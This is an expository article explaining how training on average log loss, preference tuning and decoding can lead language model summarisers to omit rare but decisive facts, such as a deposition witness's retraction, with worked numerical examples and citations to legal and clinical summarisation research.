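# Average-case training objectives and the loss of rare but decisive facts in language model summaries

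## What a summariser is trained to do, and what an average score hides

Automatic summarisation produces a short text that keeps the important content of a longer one. Large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece, now do much of this work. Law firms use them to summarise witness transcripts and hospitals to summarise patient records, often so that someone can act without reading the whole original.

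Developers train summarisation models to do well on average, and buyers mostly compare them by average scores. An average counts each kind of case in proportion to how often it occurs, so a model can raise its score while leaving out the kind of fact that appears in one record in a hundred and reverses that record's meaning, such as a witness's withdrawal of earlier testimony.

### From the next token to a summary

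A language model handles text as tokens: whole words, or fragments of words, from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Iyer and Caragea (2026) describe summarisation this way in *BLooP*. The model takes a document and picks the summary's tokens one at a time, each in light of those already picked, until it picks a token that ends the text. The procedure has no separate step that lists the document's facts and decides which ones the summary must include. A model that reasons before it answers may write such a list, but it also writes that list token by token.

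Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities, so that the tokens that really came next in the training text become more probable. The penalty is log loss, also known as cross-entropy: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.61. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) glosses the quantity as the "surprise" of the prediction. Training minimises its mean over the whole body of text:

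average loss = mean of −log p(next token | preceding tokens)

Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, gives the exact minimum of the training objective for a model with no limit on what it can represent. At that minimum, the probability of a token after a given context is the share of times it followed that context in the training data. If a phrase occurs 200 times and "not" follows it twice, "not" gets a probability of 0.01.

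Real models reach this ideal on some inputs and miss it badly on others. Izzo compared the predictions of the Pythia models, an open family with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with the counts in their training text. In a sample spread across common and uncommon inputs, the two matched almost perfectly for a fifth of the inputs. Another cluster stayed close to the greatest possible mismatch even at the end of training, and the typical input in the worst-fitting tenth had occurred only twice in the training text. Izzo attributes much of this mismatch to the counts, because one or two observed continuations are a poor guide to what could have followed. The result therefore doesn't prove that models fail on rare content, but it does establish that a smoothly falling average loss "conceals a wide range of per-sample behaviors".

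After this first pass, a model continues text but does not reliably follow a request to summarise. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the full training sequence for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. General pretraining uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and another 50 or 100 billion to extend the length of text the model can handle. Post-training then begins with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, moves to pairs of better and worse answers, and ends with reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a reward. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token loss and applies it to pairs of prompts and responses, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains. When the response is a reference summary, written by a human or otherwise approved,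 the model learns to give that summary's tokens high probability.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied an early and influential version of this recipe to summarisation alone. They fine-tuned models on Reddit posts and the summaries the posters had written. They then had people choose between pairs of summaries, trained a reward model to predict the choices, and used its score as the reward for reinforcement learning. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only been fine-tuned. The labellers' ratings improved most on coverage, meaning how much of the post's important information the summary included.

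They went beyond log loss because maximising the likelihood of human text does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as the wrong choice among synonyms. Human preferences can make that distinction. But their method rewards the summary as a whole, so a missing fact lowers the reward only if the labellers noticed such gaps and cared about them.

Many summarisers in use today have had no dedicated training of this kind. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) observe in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* that general models summarise well without it. A buyer therefore often gets whatever standard for a good summary the general training produced.

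### Omissions and decisive facts

Researchers define omission in two ways, and the same summary can have an omission under one definition and none under the other. In *Towards Understanding Omission in Dialogue Summarization*, Zou, Song and colleagues (2022) count as omitted anything in the reference summary that the model's summary lacks. In one of their examples, two friends worry that a third is depressed, and one of them plans to ask a friend who is a psychologist for advice. The model's summary mentions this friend but leaves out "psychologist". Their omission rate is the fraction of key source words appearing in the reference that are missing from the model's summary. The method is easy to automate, but it doesn't count a missing fact as an omission if the reference lacks it too, for example because the human who wrote the reference overlooked a retraction.

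Clinical studies tend to define omissions by comparing the summary with its source. *OmitEHR* (Lin and Welch, 2026) defines them as the absence of clinically important information. Evaluations now find that omissions are the most common failure in model-written summaries of patient records. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) defines an omission more specifically, as a finding, diagnosis, medication, allergy, safety instruction or red flag that is in the consultation transcript and matters to the patient's care but is missing from the note.

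For official records of any kind, the source-based meaning of "omission" is the useful one. A summary omits a fact when the source establishes it and the summary should contain it but doesn't. The idea of a decisive fact makes "should" testable. A fact in the source is decisive if leaving it out of the summary could change what a reader decides. This depends on the reader, so a penicillin allergy is decisive for a doctor about to prescribe but not for a clerk checking dates of admission. It does not depend on how often or at what length the source mentions the fact.

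### A witness who takes back an identification

A deposition is testimony that a witness gives under oath before trial, and its transcript records every question and answer. Transcripts often run to hundreds of pages, according to Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026). Their paper, *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, describes a tool they built to help lawyers check model-written summaries in the early stages of a case. Bhardwaj, Arora and Akhtar (2026) write in *Controlled Attribute-Specific Summarization of Interrogative Dialogues* that a good deposition summary lets its reader grasp the core of the testimony in a few minutes, but a bad one may leave out legally important facts.

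In an invented example, a witness in a deposition identifies a man on page 42 as the person she saw leaving a building, and she repeats this on page 58. On page 211, under further questioning, she says she cannot be sure it was him. Two passages support the summary "the witness identified the man", so a check that looks only for support in the transcript could pass it. A lawyer who relies on that summary may build a case on an identification the witness is no longer sure of.

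Real depositions have the features that make this case hard. In *Aspect Classification for Legal Depositions*, Chakravarty, Chekuri and colleagues (2020) found that a summarisation method trained on news omitted important information when applied to testimony. News articles put the main point first and return to it, while many important parts of a deposition come in the middle or near the end. A key admission may occur only once, because the attorney who obtained it deliberately avoids letting the witness elaborate. Repetition is then a misleading guide to importance, as it is in this case, where the identification appears twice, on pages 42 and 58, and the retraction appears once.

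Log loss weights every token equally, including those that carry the retraction. Suppose that a correct reference summary is 300 tokens long, and that after "she identified the man" the next token is "but", which opens the clause about page 211. If a model gives a full stop a higher probability and "but" only 0.02, the loss on that token is 3.91, which adds only 0.013 to the average over the summary. Raising the probability of "but" to 0.9 would restore the retraction, but it would lower the average loss by only about as much as making each of the other 299 tokens 1.3% more probable, which would just improve the wording.

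### Two models and one average

A group is a labelled kind of input whose results a tester measures separately. In *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, Tosh and Hsu (2021) formally define a group as a subset of the input space and note that aggregate accuracy often obscures the structure of a model's mistakes. The two groups here are ordinary transcripts and the 1% of transcripts that contain a retraction. The table scores two hypothetical models by how often their summaries keep the decisive facts.

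| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transcripts (99% of the total) | 96% | 97% |
| Transcripts with a retraction (1%) | 90% | 20% |
| Average over all transcripts | 95.94% | 96.23% |
| Expected cost per transcript if every miss costs 1 | 0.041 | 0.038 |
| Expected cost per transcript if a missed retraction costs 50 | 0.090 | 0.430 |

The average scores are 0.99 × 96 + 0.01 × 90 = 95.94 for A and 0.99 × 97 + 0.01 × 20 = 96.23 for B. Model B scores higher, although it loses 80 of every 100 retractions and A loses 10. In 10,000 transcripts, B does better than A on 99 ordinary ones and worse on 70 with retractions, and its average is higher because every transcript counts equally.

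If a missed retraction does 50 times as much harm as an ordinary miss, the expected harm for A is 0.99 × 0.04 + 0.01 × 0.10 × 50, or about 0.090. For B it is 0.99 × 0.03 + 0.01 × 0.80 × 50, or about 0.430, nearly five times as high. The factor of 50 is arbitrary, but A is the better choice whenever a missed retraction does more than about 1.41 times as much harm as an ordinary miss. Anyone who picks B on its average is in effect treating the two kinds of miss as almost equally harmful, probably without meaning to.

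The mix of cases matters as much as the costs. In an office where 5% of transcripts contain a retraction, the same models would average 95.70% for A and 93.15% for B. A published average depends on the mix of cases in the test, so a buyer whose records have a different mix may find the order reversed.

These models are invented, but researchers have measured the same pattern in medical imaging. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The model scored 0.87 overall, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.94 on scans that showed a chest drain and 0.77 on scans without one. The drain is the usual treatment, so the model did worst on untreated patients, whose condition can be life-threatening. Treated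 patients made up 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test, which raised the overall score. In a separate test on hip fractures, the overall detection rate was 98.1%, but the rate for one of the less common types was 91.1%.

Testers can also choose the wrong groups. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that one model's detection rate for enlarged hearts ranged from 39% to 60% across groups taken from patients' recorded details, and from 10% to 98% across groups found by an automated search.

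*Lexical Repetitions Lead to Rote Learning* (Choubey, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) sorted the test documents for summarisation models by how closely their reference summaries resembled summaries in the training data. On one set of news articles, scores for overlap with the reference were up to five times higher for the most familiar documents than for the most novel. One model's better average came largely from the familiar documents. The models were older and smaller than today's, so the gap may differ in current models, but an average over the whole test set would hide a gap of any size.

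An overall rating can also hide differences between qualities. Liu and colleagues had people compare human reference summaries with those of five models from early 2026. The human summaries scored higher on informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher on coherence. They argue that a single preference vote conflates these qualities and can favour a fluent summary with poor coverage.

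### Three meanings of "rare"

Engineers use "rare" to describe an unusual source document, an unusual result on one document, or an example on which the model does unusually badly. These three cases overlap less than a reader might expect.

The transcript with a retraction is a rare input. Most work on rare inputs concerns what a model remembers. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, survey failures on obscure people, specialised practices and languages with little written material, where the model has to recall something that seldom appeared in its training data. A summariser's task is easier in one respect, because page 211 is in its input. However, Badhe and colleagues cite a study in which open models missed about 60% of rare diseases even with the relevant symptoms in the prompt.

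A rare output is one the model seldom produces. Suppose that model A summarises the same deposition 1,000 times, choosing its words with some randomness, and leaves out the retraction in three of the summaries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) assigns each query a probability of triggering an unwanted behaviour, and attributes deployment risk to the few queries where that probability is highest. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), by contrast, the model always picks its most probable token, so each input has one fixed output and only the input is random.

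Model B's 80% failure rate on retractions could mean that it fails every time on 80 of every 100 transcripts, or that it fails four times in five on every transcript. Rerunning the model would never recover a missed retraction in the first case, but sometimes would in the second.

In *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Duchi and Namkoong (2018) observe that methods which optimise the average often do poorly on "hard" instances. They train against the worst mixture of cases near the observed one, which is related to minimising the average loss over the worst fraction of cases (conditional value at risk). Hard instances are those on which the model has a high loss, and they need not be important. A deposition may have a high loss because the court reporter's text is garbled or because the reference summary has an eccentric style. And if the reference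 summary leaves out page 211, a model that also omits it can have a very low loss on that transcript, so a method that searches for high losses would overlook the transcript.

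## How training on average log loss treats rare cases

An ideal model under average log loss would report every retraction that the reference summaries report, however few transcripts contain one. Averaging the loss therefore does not by itself lead a model to neglect rare cases.

### Why frequency does not change the ideal answer

Let x be a transcript and the part of the summary already written. Let p(y | x) be the true probability that a reference summary continues with token y, and q(y | x) the probability that the model assigns to y. P(x) is how often x occurs.

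expected loss at x = −Σ p(y | x) log q(y | x) = H(x) + D(x)

average loss = Σ P(x) × [H(x) + D(x)]

H(x) is the entropy of the reference summaries at that point. It depends only on them, so no model can reduce it. D(x) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p. It is never negative and equals zero only when q and p agree. The average therefore reaches its minimum when D(x) is zero for every x that ever occurs. If the references always report a retraction, p gives that continuation a probability of 1, and so does the ideal model. If retractions occur in one transcript in a million rather than one in a hundred, P(x) is smaller and a miss adds less to the average loss, but the ideal model's prediction is the same.

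Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Model B lost 80 of every 100 retractions, so it cannot be at the minimum if its references reported them all. Relatedly, *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) describes log loss as a measure of coverage, since a model can do well on it only by giving probability to everything that people actually write.

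Log loss also produces a strong correction when the model gives the correct token a low probability. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that it weights the correct token by the inverse of the model's probability for it, which is a factor of 20 at 5% and 1.1 at 90%. Converting the model's raw scores into probabilities offsets part of this difference. The net upward push on the correct token's score is one minus its probability, or 0.95 at 5% and 0.10 at 90%, so the token at 5% still gets more than nine times the push.

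This defence of log loss assumes unlimited data, a model that can represent any distribution, and training that reaches the minimum loss. It also assumes that the references report the retraction. Real training does not fully meet any of these assumptions, so the small weight of rare cases in the average matters.

### What one missing sentence adds to the loss

Suppose one reference summary in 100 reports a retraction, every summary is 300 tokens long, and the model gives only a 5% probability to starting the retraction sentence where the reference does. The loss on that one token is −ln 0.05, or about 3 nats (the unit of log loss under natural logarithms). Averaged over the 30,000 tokens of the 100 summaries, this is about 0.0001 nats per token.

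A developer who watches the average is unlikely to notice such a small amount. If the losses on single tokens vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 nat, the average over 30,000 tokens has a standard error of about 0.006 nats, nearly sixty times the effect of the missing sentence. Comparing two models on the same summaries removes much of this noise, but the developer still can't tell from the difference in averages which tokens caused it.

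The same arithmetic applies to early stopping. Developers often end training, or choose which version of a model to keep, when the average loss on held-out text stops falling. The model may still be improving on retractions at that point, but an improvement that lowers the average loss by only 0.0001 nats per token is too small to prolong training.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that three research groups found that models' average perplexity on long texts (the exponential of the average log loss) did not track how well the models understood those texts. A variant called LongPPL, which counts only the tokens whose prediction depends on the context, did track comprehension. The losses on individual tokens therefore contained information about comprehension that averaging over all tokens obscured.

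### An artificial language with known probabilities

Finite data creates a different difficulty, because a model can fit its training text perfectly and still give the wrong probabilities on new text. No two depositions are alike, so a model summarising a new one always has to generalise from others. Izzo notes that even a string of 20 tokens is unlikely to occur twice in a large training corpus, unless someone has duplicated a longer passage containing it.

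Measuring that error is hard because nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) avoided this problem by building a language whose probabilities they could compute. They trained a medium-sized GPT-2, an early OpenAI model design, from scratch on 1.5 million sentences of web text and treated the sentences it generated as the language, since the model gives every possible string an exact probability. They drew one million sentences from it and used them to train two sizes of GPT-2 and an LSTM, an older kind of network. They compared each new model's probabilities with the true ones on 500,000 fresh sentences.

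The new models gave most of the fresh sentences too little probability, and the rarer the sentence, the larger the shortfall. The medium GPT-2 was only slightly better than the small one. By about its fifth pass through the data, it matched the true probabilities of its training sentences almost perfectly, including the rare ones. But the shortfall on fresh sentences persisted, and the gap between rarer and more common ones hardly changed during training. The model therefore had trouble generalising to new rare sentences rather than fitting the ones it had seen.

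When LeBrun and colleagues trained models on 30 million sentences, more data reduced the error at first, but the error then levelled off. Pretrained GPT-2 models showed the same pattern when fine-tuned on the artificial language.

Probabilities must add up to one, so the missing probability had to go to other strings. LeBrun and colleagues applied 30 successive random edits to each test sentence, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens, and scored the 15 million resulting strings. The model gave too much probability to the heavily edited, ill-formed strings but not to the common sentences, so in effect it had spread its probability too evenly.

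That finding limits what the experiment can explain about summaries. A summariser that writes "she identified the man" and stops gives a common statement instead of a rare one, but LeBrun and colleagues did not find that probability shifted from rare outputs to common ones. The outputs they studied are also rare only in a very broad sense. Even "so what's going to happen?" has a probability of about 1 in 36 million in their artificial language, so almost any sentence in a summary would count as rare. Their models also wrote without a source document. LeBrun and colleagues caution that their language is probably less structured than a natural one, although they expected this to make it easier to learn.

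### What larger models have changed

Later experiments have used larger models, though they measure different things. Cao and colleagues studied models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and no post-training, comparing each model's average log loss on its own output with that on human text. The two should be equal, but the loss on the model's own output rose as the text grew longer. They attribute this to the model sooner or later producing a token it has seldom seen in that context, after which the text goes wrong.

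On encyclopedia articles and stories, larger models did little better than smaller ones. Cao and colleagues calculate that, at a rate of improvement typical of such text, cutting the error tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. On computer code, where rare tokens make up less of the total, the error fell faster as models grew, as their theory predicts. This is evidence that some difficulties with rare outputs persist at scale, but it is indirect evidence for summarisation because the models were continuing a short passage and had no long document to summarise.

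Limited capacity has a more abrupt effect. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed 320,000 invented biographies into ordinary web text and trained models on the mixture. A model with 70 million parameters memorised almost nothing from the biographies when they made up 25% of the data or less, but memorised steadily more as their share rose above 30%. Longer training barely helped; at a share of 20%, accuracy stayed near zero even after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times.

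Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack. Its capacity is limited, so it lowers its total loss most by using each unit of capacity where it reduces loss the most. Below a certain share of the training data, the biographies never reduce loss enough to be given any capacity. They found similar thresholds in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and for the skill of calculating the slope of a line between two points.

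*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) examines how common material crowds out rare material during training. In its mathematical model, training retains features in order of their frequency multiplied by how much they reduce the loss. A rare feature must therefore reduce the loss a great deal each time it appears to displace a common one. Each task in this model was learnable on its own, so the small networks failed because the tasks competed.

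Huang and colleagues then tested the idea in real pretraining. They inserted examples of two artificial tasks into the training text of OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. One task was to compare tokens by a hidden order, and the other was a form of addition. The frequency of examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch of training text to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were infrequent, and they could then solve examples they had never seen. In the smaller models, a rare example moved the parameters in the right direction, but updates from ordinary text undid the change before the next example appeared. Bunching the examples, with long gaps between bunches, made learning worse even with the same total number of examples.

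How quickly a model learns rare words also depends on the training algorithm. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) found in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* that under plain gradient descent, the loss on infrequent words falls more slowly than the loss on frequent ones. The difference is much smaller with Adam, which most developers of language models use or adapt.

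These results are fairly encouraging for summarisation by the leading models, which are much larger than 4 billion parameters, and because one statement correcting another appears in many kinds of text. An office that runs a small model on its own computers, perhaps after fine-tuning it on a few thousand transcripts, has more reason to worry. Both conclusions are extrapolations, since Huang and colleagues did not test larger models or ones trained for much longer, and their tasks were only three tokens long.

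### Shortcuts that work on most documents

A model can also reach a low average loss by learning a rule that is right for most documents and wrong for the rest. For depositions, the rule might be to report what the witness said first and ignore later changes. Log loss gives the model only a weak incentive to replace such a rule.

Suppose again that 1% of transcripts contain a retraction, and that the model cannot tell which ones. It minimises its expected loss by giving the token that opens the retraction clause a probability of 1% every time. That loss is −0.01 ln 0.01 − 0.99 ln 0.99, or 0.056 nats per summary. A model that recognised every retraction would have no loss at that point, so learning to recognise them would save 0.056 nats per summary on that token, or about 0.0002 nats per token averaged over the whole summary. If the ordering in Huang and colleagues' mathematical model holds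 for summarisers, any regularity that needs the same capacity and reduces loss by more than this will take priority over recognising retractions.

The classic example of a shortcut comes from news summarisation, where systems that build summaries by selecting whole sentences from an article learned to rely on each sentence's position. *Countering the Effects of Lead Bias in News Summarization via Multi-Stage Training* (2019) cites earlier work on such systems, in which as many as 58% of the selected sentences came from the article's opening. Shuffling the sentences of the training articles hurt performance considerably on news but not in other domains, and further experiments showed that the drop came mainly from the loss of position cues.

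This tendency is much weaker in newer models. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) measured how similar model-written summaries were to each part of their source. Average similarity ranged from 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning and from 0.820 to 0.840 for the end. Only 4% to 8% of the summaries were clearly more similar to the beginning than to the middle.

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested how accurately models answered a question when the one document containing the answer was placed at different positions among 20. In English, the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 2.1 points for GPT-5.2. Gaps were often larger in other languages, and models that reason at length before answering were almost unaffected. A strong model's summary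 is therefore unlikely to omit a retraction on page 211 simply because of where it appears. But these tests may understate the effect of position on summaries, because a request for a summary doesn't direct the model to a particular fact as a question does.

Besides relying on position, a model can take the shortcut of copying the source. Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021, *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*) tracked two summarisation models, BART and PEGASUS, during fine-tuning on news articles and interviews. On datasets where many reference summaries copied the source closely, the models learned to copy early and never reached the references' average level of rewording. For BART, the probability of the harder, reworded references kept rising during training but stayed well below that of the copied ones, and the model's summaries remained too close to the source. Similarly, a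 model's loss on retractions can fall steadily without any more retractions appearing in its output.

Goyal and colleagues also found that, during fine-tuning, models learned errors in the references later and with less confidence than correct facts. One reference summary for an article about a suspect package contained the unsupported word "Party", which BART learned long after "package". A rarely reported retraction may well resemble such an error during training, because its loss would also stay high. Loss truncation, which ignores high-loss tokens, could therefore discard the retraction along with the errors, while conditional value at risk, which gives extra weight to the worst cases, could reinforce the errors along with the retraction.

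### Omissions inherited from the references

The mathematical argument for log loss is that the ideal model matches the reference summaries. If those summaries leave out a fact the reader needs, the ideal model leaves it out too.

Human summaries omit a lot. *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024) cites figures that Kripalani and colleagues published in 2007 on discharge summaries, which hospitals write when a patient leaves. Test results still pending at discharge were missing from 65% of them, discharge medications from 2% to 40%, and follow-up plans from 2% to 43%. One reason is that doctors have little time to write summaries and little training in how to write them.

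Suppose the reference summaries in a training set omit pending results at the same 65% rate, and nothing in the records predicts which references will mention them. The ideal model then gives a mention a probability of 35%. If the decoding rule always picks the more probable option, the summaries will never mention pending results, so the omission rate will rise from 65% in the references to 100% in the output.

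References can also contain facts that the input does not explicitly support. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) compared doctors' discharge summaries with the earlier notes that a model would receive as input. The doctors' and models' summaries contained similar numbers of facts that the notes supported, but the doctors' summaries contained many more facts that the notes did not explicitly support, including some learned only at discharge. A model cannot predict those facts by reading its input more carefully, so they raise the part of the loss that no model can remove. This makes the small contribution of a missed retraction even harder to detect.

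A model can write more complete summaries than the people it learns from. In *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (2023), clinicians compared summaries of radiology reports, patient questions and progress notes. They rated the best model's summaries as more complete than those of medical experts on all three tasks, at about the same length. In one case the model included low blood pressure and anaemia, which the expert had missed, but left out the patient's history of high blood pressure. General training can evidently make a model more thorough than a particular set of reference summaries, but fine-tuning heavily on incomplete references risks losing that advantage.

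### Facts to recall and facts on the page

Much of the literature on rare facts concerns information that seldom appears in the training data, which Badhe and colleagues call long-tail knowledge in their 2026 survey. In law, for example, models may answer bar exam questions well but invent answers about local statutes or the procedural rules of lower courts.

The survey traces these failures to several stages. During pretraining, a fact's expected influence on the parameters is proportional to its frequency, and updates from common material can overwrite rare facts. Tokenisers break rare names into many fragments, which makes the names harder to learn as units. Rare facts also share parameters with common ones, which interfere with them. Badhe and colleagues also argue that a model can often lower its loss by predicting a generic continuation instead of the rare true one. That holds only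 if the model has not stored the fact, because otherwise the true continuation always has the lower loss.

When page 211 is in its input, a summariser has to notice that one passage withdraws another and carry the change into the summary. This is a general skill that doesn't require a stored fact about the witness. Izzo points out that language models can make sensible predictions even on half-random text unlike anything in their training data, partly because they have learned to continue patterns from the input.

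*GRAFT* (2026) directly compares the two situations in diffusion language models, a less common type that refines a whole passage from noise instead of writing it token by token. When these models wrote freely, they matched human text almost exactly in their use of common words but underused rare ones, and the shortfall in the rarest words did not shrink as the models grew from 105 to 652 million parameters. In translation, where a model can copy rare words from the source, the problem largely disappeared.

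The findings on memorised facts, such as the thresholds for biographies, are therefore weak evidence of whether a summariser will report what is on the page. The findings on skills are more relevant. A small model may fail to learn an infrequent skill, such as computing a slope or spotting a retraction, and it will then lack that skill for every document that needs it. The effects of dilution, shortcuts and incomplete references apply in full, because none of them depends on where the fact is stored.

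A model may also fail to rely on the source even when it is in the input. *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* (2021) compared the words predicted by summarisation models with those predicted by models that had not seen the article. For some words the predictions agreed closely, which suggests that the choice came from earlier training. If a phrase like "identified the man" usually settles the question in the training data, the patterns learned from that data could outweigh the testimony on page 211.

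Many decisive facts in medicine require a model to recall knowledge as well as read the text. In the rare-disease study that Badhe and colleagues cite, the models still had to recall which disease the symptoms pointed to. Similarly, a patient's record may mention only once a drug that is dangerous to combine with the one a doctor is about to prescribe. The model needs rare knowledge to recognise that the drug belongs in the summary, though not to copy its name.

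## How preference tuning and decoding favour the typical answer

A model can detect that page 211 withdraws the identification and still omit the retraction from its summary. After training on reference summaries, the model assigns a probability to every possible summary. Preference tuning then shifts probability towards the summaries that raters like, and the decoding rule uses the resulting probabilities to produce a single text. Either step can make the model almost never mention a fact that it would otherwise have mentioned often.

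### What preference tuning optimises

The standard objective, as Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) set it out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, balances reward against change. Let π_base(y | x) be the probability that the model gave to summary y of transcript x before tuning, π(y | x) the probability it gives afterwards, and r(x, y) the reward. Tuning looks for the π that maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

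KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the tuned model has moved from the base model. The penalty keeps the model from drifting into strange text that happens to earn a high reward. A larger β weakens the penalty, so tuning favours reward more strongly. Some papers instead use β for the weight of the penalty, which is the reciprocal of β here. The objective averages over all transcripts, although risk-averse preference tuning gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

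The optimum has a simple form:

π*(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible summaries, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Written in terms of π*, the objective for a single transcript is (1/β) × [log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π*)]. Only the KL term depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*. The best tuned model therefore multiplies each base probability by exp(βr) and divides by Z(x).

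Suppose the base model mentions the retraction in 40% of its summaries, and β is 10. Raters slightly prefer the smoother summary that leaves the retraction out, so that summary's reward is 0.2 higher. Tuning divides the odds of a mention by exp(10 × 0.2), or 7.39, so they fall from 0.4/0.6, or 0.667, to 0.090, a probability of about 8%. The mention rate would be 20% with β at 5 and 1.2% with β at 20.

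A reward gap of 0.2 is small. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability of preferring one answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)), so a gap of 0.2 means that raters choose the smoother summary 55% of the time. The method amplifies slight preferences in either direction. If the same 55% had favoured the summary with the retraction, the mention rate would have risen from 40% to 83%.

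*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a paper on training models to check reasoning, derives the same optimum and notes that every option the base model could produce keeps a probability above zero. A tuned model can therefore still report the retraction, but this gives no useful lower limit on how often it will do so.

### How a majority becomes near-unanimity

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves the general result for raters who disagree. If a share p of raters prefers one of two answers, optimal tuning multiplies that answer's base probability by p^β and the other's by (1 − p)^β. (The paper's β is the reciprocal of the one used here.) With an 80/20 split, equal base probabilities and a β of 10, the odds are 4^10 to 1, so the majority's answer appears 99.9999% of the time. Slocum and colleagues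 report that developers typically use values equivalent to a β between 10 and 100, which puts the retraction example at the low end of the range.

The result describes the optimum, so a better training algorithm would reach the narrow distribution more reliably. GX-Chen et al. (2026) make this point in their title, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*. "Mode collapse" is the usual name for a model concentrating on one or a few outputs when it should produce many.

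Real tuning can fall well short of the optimum. In one experiment, Dierking and colleagues trained reward models on choices split 55/45. The median learned reward gap was at most 0.01, far below the 0.2 that the Bradley–Terry formula implies. With a gap of 0.01 and β at 10, the mention rate would fall only from 40% to 37.6%. Each reward model was trained on fewer than 260 comparisons, in a single pass, so a developer with more data might get closer to 0.2. A buyer can't infer the size of the effect from β and the raters' votes alone.

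### Typicality bias and what raters can see

Raters might prefer the summary without the retraction because it reads more like other summaries. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this tendency to favour familiar text typicality bias. They model the reward as the answer's true usefulness plus α times its log-probability under the base model. To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had scored as equally correct and tested whether the more probable answer got the higher helpfulness rating. The more probable answer tended to be rated higher, and α was 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model. An answer's chance of getting the higher rating rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in probability went from one standard deviation below average to one above.

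When two answers are equally useful, the optimum of preference tuning raises their base probabilities to the power 1 + αβ. With α at 0.57 and β at 10, the exponent is 6.7, and a fact mentioned in 40% of the base model's summaries would appear in only 6% after tuning. But this formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while α was estimated from the average log-probability per token. If raters respond to the average, the mention rate for a 300-token summary would fall only to 39.8%. There is good evidence that tuning favours typical answers, but the size of this bias is unknown when the typical summary omits just one sentence.

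The bias also appears weaker in summarisation. Zhang and colleagues checked 2,500 pairs of Reddit post summaries from the preference data that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. People preferred the more probable summary in 51.6% to 56.4% of pairs, depending on which of five base models supplied the probabilities. The lowest figure is within sampling error of chance. In three other preference datasets, the range was 56.2% to 61.7%.

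Raters who see only the summaries have no way to know what is missing. If the model mentions the witness's retraction 40% of the time and a rater compares two of its summaries, both will omit it in 36% of pairs. In another 48%, one summary will mention it and the other won't. The rater can't tell whether the witness really changed her account or the model invented the change, and may well prefer the summary that reports her identification without the retraction.

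Raters who check the transcript can reverse this preference for the smoother summary. Suppose that raters who don't check choose the smoother summary 60% of the time, and that those who do always choose the one with the retraction. Most choices will then favour the summary with the retraction if more than one rater in six checks. Checking a Reddit post takes a minute, but checking a transcript of several hundred pages for every comparison is expensive.

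Further rounds of comparison may not correct the error. Song (2026) points out in the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* that tuning acts only on the responses developers sample. Once the mention rate has fallen to 8%, both summaries omit the retraction in about 84% of pairs, so even a careful rater cannot choose one that mentions it. Song also notes that a single overall judgement is too coarse for long texts, whose strengths and errors are unevenly spread.

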